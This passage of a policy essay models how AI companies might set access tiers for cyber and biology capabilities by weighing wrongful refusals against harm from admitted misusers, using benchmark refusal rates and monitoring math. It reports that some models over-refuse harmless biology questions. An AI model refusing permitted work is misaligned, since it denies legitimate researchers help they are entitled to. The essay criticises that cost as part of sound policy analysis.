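Nobody can measure p for a single applicant, but a company can apply the rule to a whole screen. In the invented pool of 100,000 applicants with 20 misusers, the original screen refuses 625 legitimate users for each misuser it stops. If refusing a legitimate user loses $2,000 of value, stopping each misuser costs $1.25 million, so the screen is worthwhile only if an admitted misuser would do more harm than that.

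Suppose the company tightens the screen so that it stops 18 misusers instead of 16 but refuses 20 per cent of legitimate users instead of 10 per cent. Each row of the table compares a screen with the one in the row above.

| Screen | Misusers stopped | Legitimate users refused | Further refusals per further misuser stopped | Worthwhile if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – |
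| Original | 16 | 9,998 | 625 | $1.25 million |
| Stricter | 18 | 19,996 | 4,999 | $10 million |
| Refuse everyone | 20 | 99,980 | 39,992 | $80 million |

A company that relies on averages could choose the worse screen. For each misuser it stops, the stricter screen refuses about 1,111 legitimate users, at a cost of $2.2 million. A company that puts H at $5 million might therefore adopt it. That would gain the company $50 million compared with having no screen, but the original screen would gain it $60 million.

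Giving the two error rates equal weight doesn't work either. *Inclusion and Exclusion Errors in a 10-Person Economy*, an extract from the World Bank's targeting book, recommends the targeting differential, which is the share of intended recipients a programme reaches minus the share of everyone else it reaches. The original screen admits 90 per cent of legitimate users and 20 per cent of misusers, a difference of 70 points. The stricter screen admits 80 and 10 per cent, which is also a difference of 70 points, even though the two screens suit very different levels of harm.

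These figures leave out the cost of running the screen. If each application took $100 worth of the company's and the applicant's time, the total would be $10 million, and the original screen would be worthwhile only if H exceeded about $1.9 million.

B also varies between applicants. If H is $10 million, the company should refuse a typical applicant whose chance of being a misuser is above about one in 5,000. For the maintainer of a program that millions of people run, B might be $200,000, which would raise the threshold to about one in 51. Evidence of need therefore helps the company estimate the loss from a wrongful refusal, though it reveals little about intent. Applicants can exaggerate their importance, so the company should rely on facts it can check, such as how many other programs depend on the maintainer's code.

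### Admit, check further or refuse

A doctor who is unsure can order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore sets two thresholds, one for when to test and another for when to treat without testing.

A reviewer at an AI company could likewise phone a client whom a penetration testing firm has named. Suppose the call costs $100, exposes half of misusers and wrongly discredits 1 per cent of legitimate users. With B at $2,000 and H at $10 million, the reviewer should admit applicants without a call if their chance of being misusers is below about one in 42,000, refuse them without one if it is above about one in 2,700, and make the call for everyone in between, including an average applicant from the invented pool.

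Extra checks near the line may also make decisions fairer. Hanna and Olken compared households with nearly the same living standard. With cut-offs in the middle of the range, the proxy means test treated them differently about 30 per cent of the time in Indonesia and 20 per cent in Peru. A certificate requirement could likewise lead to different decisions for two similar testing firms, and a phone call would give the reviewer something else to judge them by.

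### How the answer shifts with the capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. It would allow anonymous use of learning tools, require identification for research tools, and reserve frontier systems for vetted organisations and purposes. This ranks the tiers, but a company still needs to estimate harm to decide where each one begins.

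*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for cyberattacks. It estimates the harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. The last column below multiplies the paper's figures for chance of success and damage per success to give the expected harm of one more attempt by someone using a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

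| Attack | Damage if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for a password | $10,000 | 12% | $1,200 |
| Ransomware against a small firm | $550,000 | 30% | $165,000 |
| Ransomware against a large firm | $4 million | 60% | $2.4 million |
| Compromise of a software supplier | $500 million | 1% | $5 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | $3 billion | 0.2% | $6 million |
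| National-scale compromise | $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million |

On these figures, the original screen is worth its cost only if a misuser would make about 1,000 phishing attempts or attack one large firm. Someone who attacked five large firms would do $12 million of expected harm, enough to justify the stricter screen. Most of these values are the paper's own illustrative priors, so the ranking is more useful than the amounts.

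Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much vetting helps. They assume that trusted access leaves low-skilled attackers with 0.1 per cent of the exposure that public access would create, and state-level attackers with 9 per cent, because a state can use front companies and insiders. Under these assumptions, vetting reduces the expected harm from $67.9 billion a year to $0.32 billion. They describe the percentages as targets for an audit, not measurements. Screens that ask for credentials probably miss 50 to 90 per cent of the misusers who apply. If so, trusted access could achieve such reductions only if most misusers never applied or monitoring stopped them later.

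Better open models reduce both B and H. If both fall by half, B ÷ (B + H) doesn't change, but the screen prevents only half as much harm for the same amount of paperwork. If H falls faster than B, the company should lower its entry standard.

### Entry checks and monitoring

Breaking into a company's network usually takes many steps, and the AI company can watch most of those that its model carries out. Suppose an attack takes n steps and does no damage until the last one. If monitoring has a chance m of catching and stopping the attacker at each step, the expected harm falls to

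H × (1 − m)ⁿ

The cyber test that Anterola and colleagues use has 32 steps. With m at only 5 per cent, monitoring across all 32 steps reduces an expected harm of $20 million to $3.9 million. In the invented pool, the company could then return to the original, less strict screen and admit nearly 10,000 more legitimate users. If a single answer were enough to cause the harm, the same monitoring would reduce the expected harm only to $19 million.

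The formula holds only if each step gives monitoring an independent chance to catch a misuser. A misuser whose work looks just like an authorised penetration test may pass every check for the same reason. If half of misusers can do this, the expected harm is about $12 million, and the stricter screen is worthwhile again. Monitoring also has to be fast, since an AI agent may finish all 32 steps before anyone reads the first alert.

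Where monitoring works, it stops misusers while excluding far fewer legitimate users than a stricter entry screen would. In the earlier example, monitoring wrongly removed about 300 legitimate users for each misuser it caught, while tightening the entry screen refused another 4,999 for each misuser it stopped. A company can therefore make entry fairly easy for work such as malware analysis, provided it can suspend an account before serious damage occurs.

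Biology is harder to monitor. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Many of the main barriers are physical or depend on laboratory skill, which reduces H because information alone doesn't produce a weapon. But the AI company can't see what happens in a laboratory, and revoking an account doesn't take back an answer the user already has. Entry requirements therefore have to be stricter for this work, and the company should withhold some answers from all users.

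### BioTIER's three classes of biology question

*BioTIER* shows how a company might draw these lines. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions and sorted them into three classes:

| Class | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from researchers who test the safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists under institutional oversight |
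| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The first class includes detailed help with obtaining dangerous pathogens or getting round the checks on DNA orders. The second covers general methods for engineering viruses, which vaccine researchers also use. The third contains ordinary biology and harmless questions that mention sensitive subjects such as viruses or weapons. Models should answer these questions.

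Refusing everyone does little harm when few legitimate users need the material. In the invented pool, that policy was worthwhile only if H exceeded $80 million, because it turned away 80,000 more legitimate users than the stricter screen did. If only one in 100 of them ever needed the answer, the average loss would be $20 and the break-even point would fall to $800,000. The first class should therefore stay narrow. If a company widened it to cover most of virology, B would rise and the case for refusing everyone would weaken.

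BioTIER's results for 52 models look a little like Hanna and Olken's curve. The models that refused the most questions from the two restricted classes also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the restricted questions but answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 per cent of the restricted questions.

However, a model can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. Between May and July 2026, the share of restricted questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, and the model still answered almost all of the harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes most wrongful refusals to misjudgements near the boundary between safe and dangerous topics. A company with many such refusals should try to improve its filters before it changes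 who may pass them.

The benchmark doesn't test whether the middle class would work, because no verified users took part. *BioTIER* lists shared credentials, uneven oversight between institutions, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent as unsolved problems. The benchmark also counts any substantive answer, even an inaccurate one, so the fact that DeepSeek answers doesn't prove that it is a good substitute for a stronger model.

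There is no equally simple way to sort cyber requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing whole topics works badly, and recommends judging each request on several features that affect whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Companies could then set different limits for different levels of risk. A tiered programme could assess every user's requests the same way and allow riskier ones in the higher tiers.

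### When nobody knows how large the harm is

Estimates of H are least reliable for the most capable AI, where they matter most. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts how AI would change a ransomware attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that each step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

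Biology has even less evidence. Anterola and colleagues point out that modern history contains almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can check a model's predictions against real attacks.

A company doesn't need a precise estimate of H to use the rule, only enough to know which row of the break-even table applies. The original screen is the best of the four options for any H between $1.25 million and $10 million, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two or three will often lead to the same choice.

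The company should set H to the average of the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities, rather than to the most likely harm. If H has a 90% chance of being $1 million and a 10% chance of being $100 million, the average is $10.9 million. A company that used $1 million would not screen users, even though the average justifies the stricter screen. This kind of uncertainty is a reason for caution, especially in the first months after a release.

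Refusing everyone is roughly right for the narrow material in BioTIER's first class. If one misuser could start a pandemic that kills millions of people, H is so large that even a tiny p would justify a refusal. This argument is less convincing for general work on viruses, for three reasons.

First, H is an expected value, so it already includes the chance that the attack fails. Suppose a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage and the model gives a misuser an additional one in 100,000 chance of causing it. H is then $100 million, which is very large, but the company can still compare it with other dollar amounts.

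Second, only the additional chance of harm from granting access counts. If the misuser could get almost the same help from an open model, refusing them prevents much less than $100 million of harm.

Third, legitimate users may help prevent the same catastrophe. If 1,000 vaccine researchers with access would together reduce the expected damage by one part in 100,000, their work is also worth $100 million, or $100,000 each. With B at $2,000, the company should refuse anyone with more than a one in 50,000 chance of being a misuser. With B at $100,000, the threshold rises to about one in 1,000. If the company counts the catastrophes caused by misusers but leaves out those prevented by researchers, it will refuse too many people.

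Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their cyber estimate, which sets the benefit to defenders at zero. They show that their conclusion about public access still holds even if defenders cancel out all the harm from the most common attacks, because $18.25 billion a year in harm would remain. This is an argument against giving a model like Mythos to everyone, but it doesn't show how strict a vetted tier should be.

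The company's interests can distort these estimates. It would get much of the blame if an approved user attacked a hospital, but it bears little of the loss when a refused researcher fails to find a flaw. It also earns money from the users it admits. Publishing the assumed values of B and H for each tier would let outsiders object to them.

### A starting point for each tier

The table applies this reasoning to the kinds of work that companies now restrict. Its entries are judgements, and a company should revise them as it gets more evidence.

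| Work | Harm from an admitted misuser | Entry | After entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in one's own code | Low | Open to everyone | Ordinary safeguards |
| Malware analysis and incident response | Low to moderate | Identity and a short description of the work | Automated monitoring |
| Exploit development and penetration testing | High, usually over many steps | Evidence that is hard to fake, with extra checks in doubtful cases | Close monitoring and fast suspension |
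| Testing power grids and similar systems | Very high | Individual review of the organisation and the project | Human review and few users |
| Dual-use biology | High, sometimes from a few answers | An institution that vouches for the user and the project | Comparison of requests with the declared project |
| The most dangerous biology | Possibly catastrophic | Refused, except to researchers who test safeguards | Separate supervision |

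Current practice is stricter than this in one respect, because individuals generally can't apply to either company for the tier that covers penetration testing. Individuals have no colleagues who might notice misuse, but that is a better reason to ask them for more evidence, or to let them test only systems they have proved they control, than to exclude every bug bounty hunter regardless of their record.

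### What to measure before changing a threshold

The first thresholds will be guesses. To improve them, a company would need to measure:

- how many refusals were wrong, from a random sample that includes people who didn't appeal
- how many fictitious misusers get approved, when the company pays testers to apply
- how many steps of a staged attack an approved account can complete before the company suspends it
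- how often thieves take over accounts, and how often users obtain access through a reseller or a front company
- what refused applicants did instead, including which other models they used and how much time they lost
- how well the best open models do the same work, with a new test after each major release

The company could also verify a random share of approved applicants in more depth. In the Indonesian experiment that required households to apply, officials visited some of those that had passed the test to check their answers. Hanna and Olken note that this cost much less than visiting everyone. An AI company could similarly phone an applicant's clients or inspect permission for a recent penetration test. Applicants who know they might be checked also have a reason to be honest.

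None of these measurements shows whether the entry standard is too high. To find out, the company could admit a random sample of applicants who fell just short of it and compare their work and any misuse with that of applicants who narrowly passed.

Such trials are practical only in low tiers. Suppose a misuser in a defensive tier would do $100,000 of harm (H) and B is $2,000. The company should then admit any group in which fewer than about 2 per cent are misusers. If 150 trial users produced no misuse, and the company would have noticed any, it could be reasonably confident that the rate was below 2 per cent. If H is $10 million instead, the threshold falls to one in 5,000, and the company would need about 15,000 trial users without an incident. A trial in that tier would also put other people at serious risk.

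Trials are more informative about B, because useful work is far more common than misuse. If applicants without certificates report as many valid flaws as those with them, the certificate requirement is excluding valuable users. The company should then accept other evidence, unless it has a specific reason to think the certificate keeps out misusers.

An AI company should review its thresholds whenever it releases a stronger model, an open model catches up or an approved user causes harm. It should also rerun its tests between releases. In BioTIER's repeat tests, GPT-5.5 refused 67.2 per cent of the restricted questions in May but only 52.3 per cent in July, so a threshold based on the May figure would have been too lenient by July.
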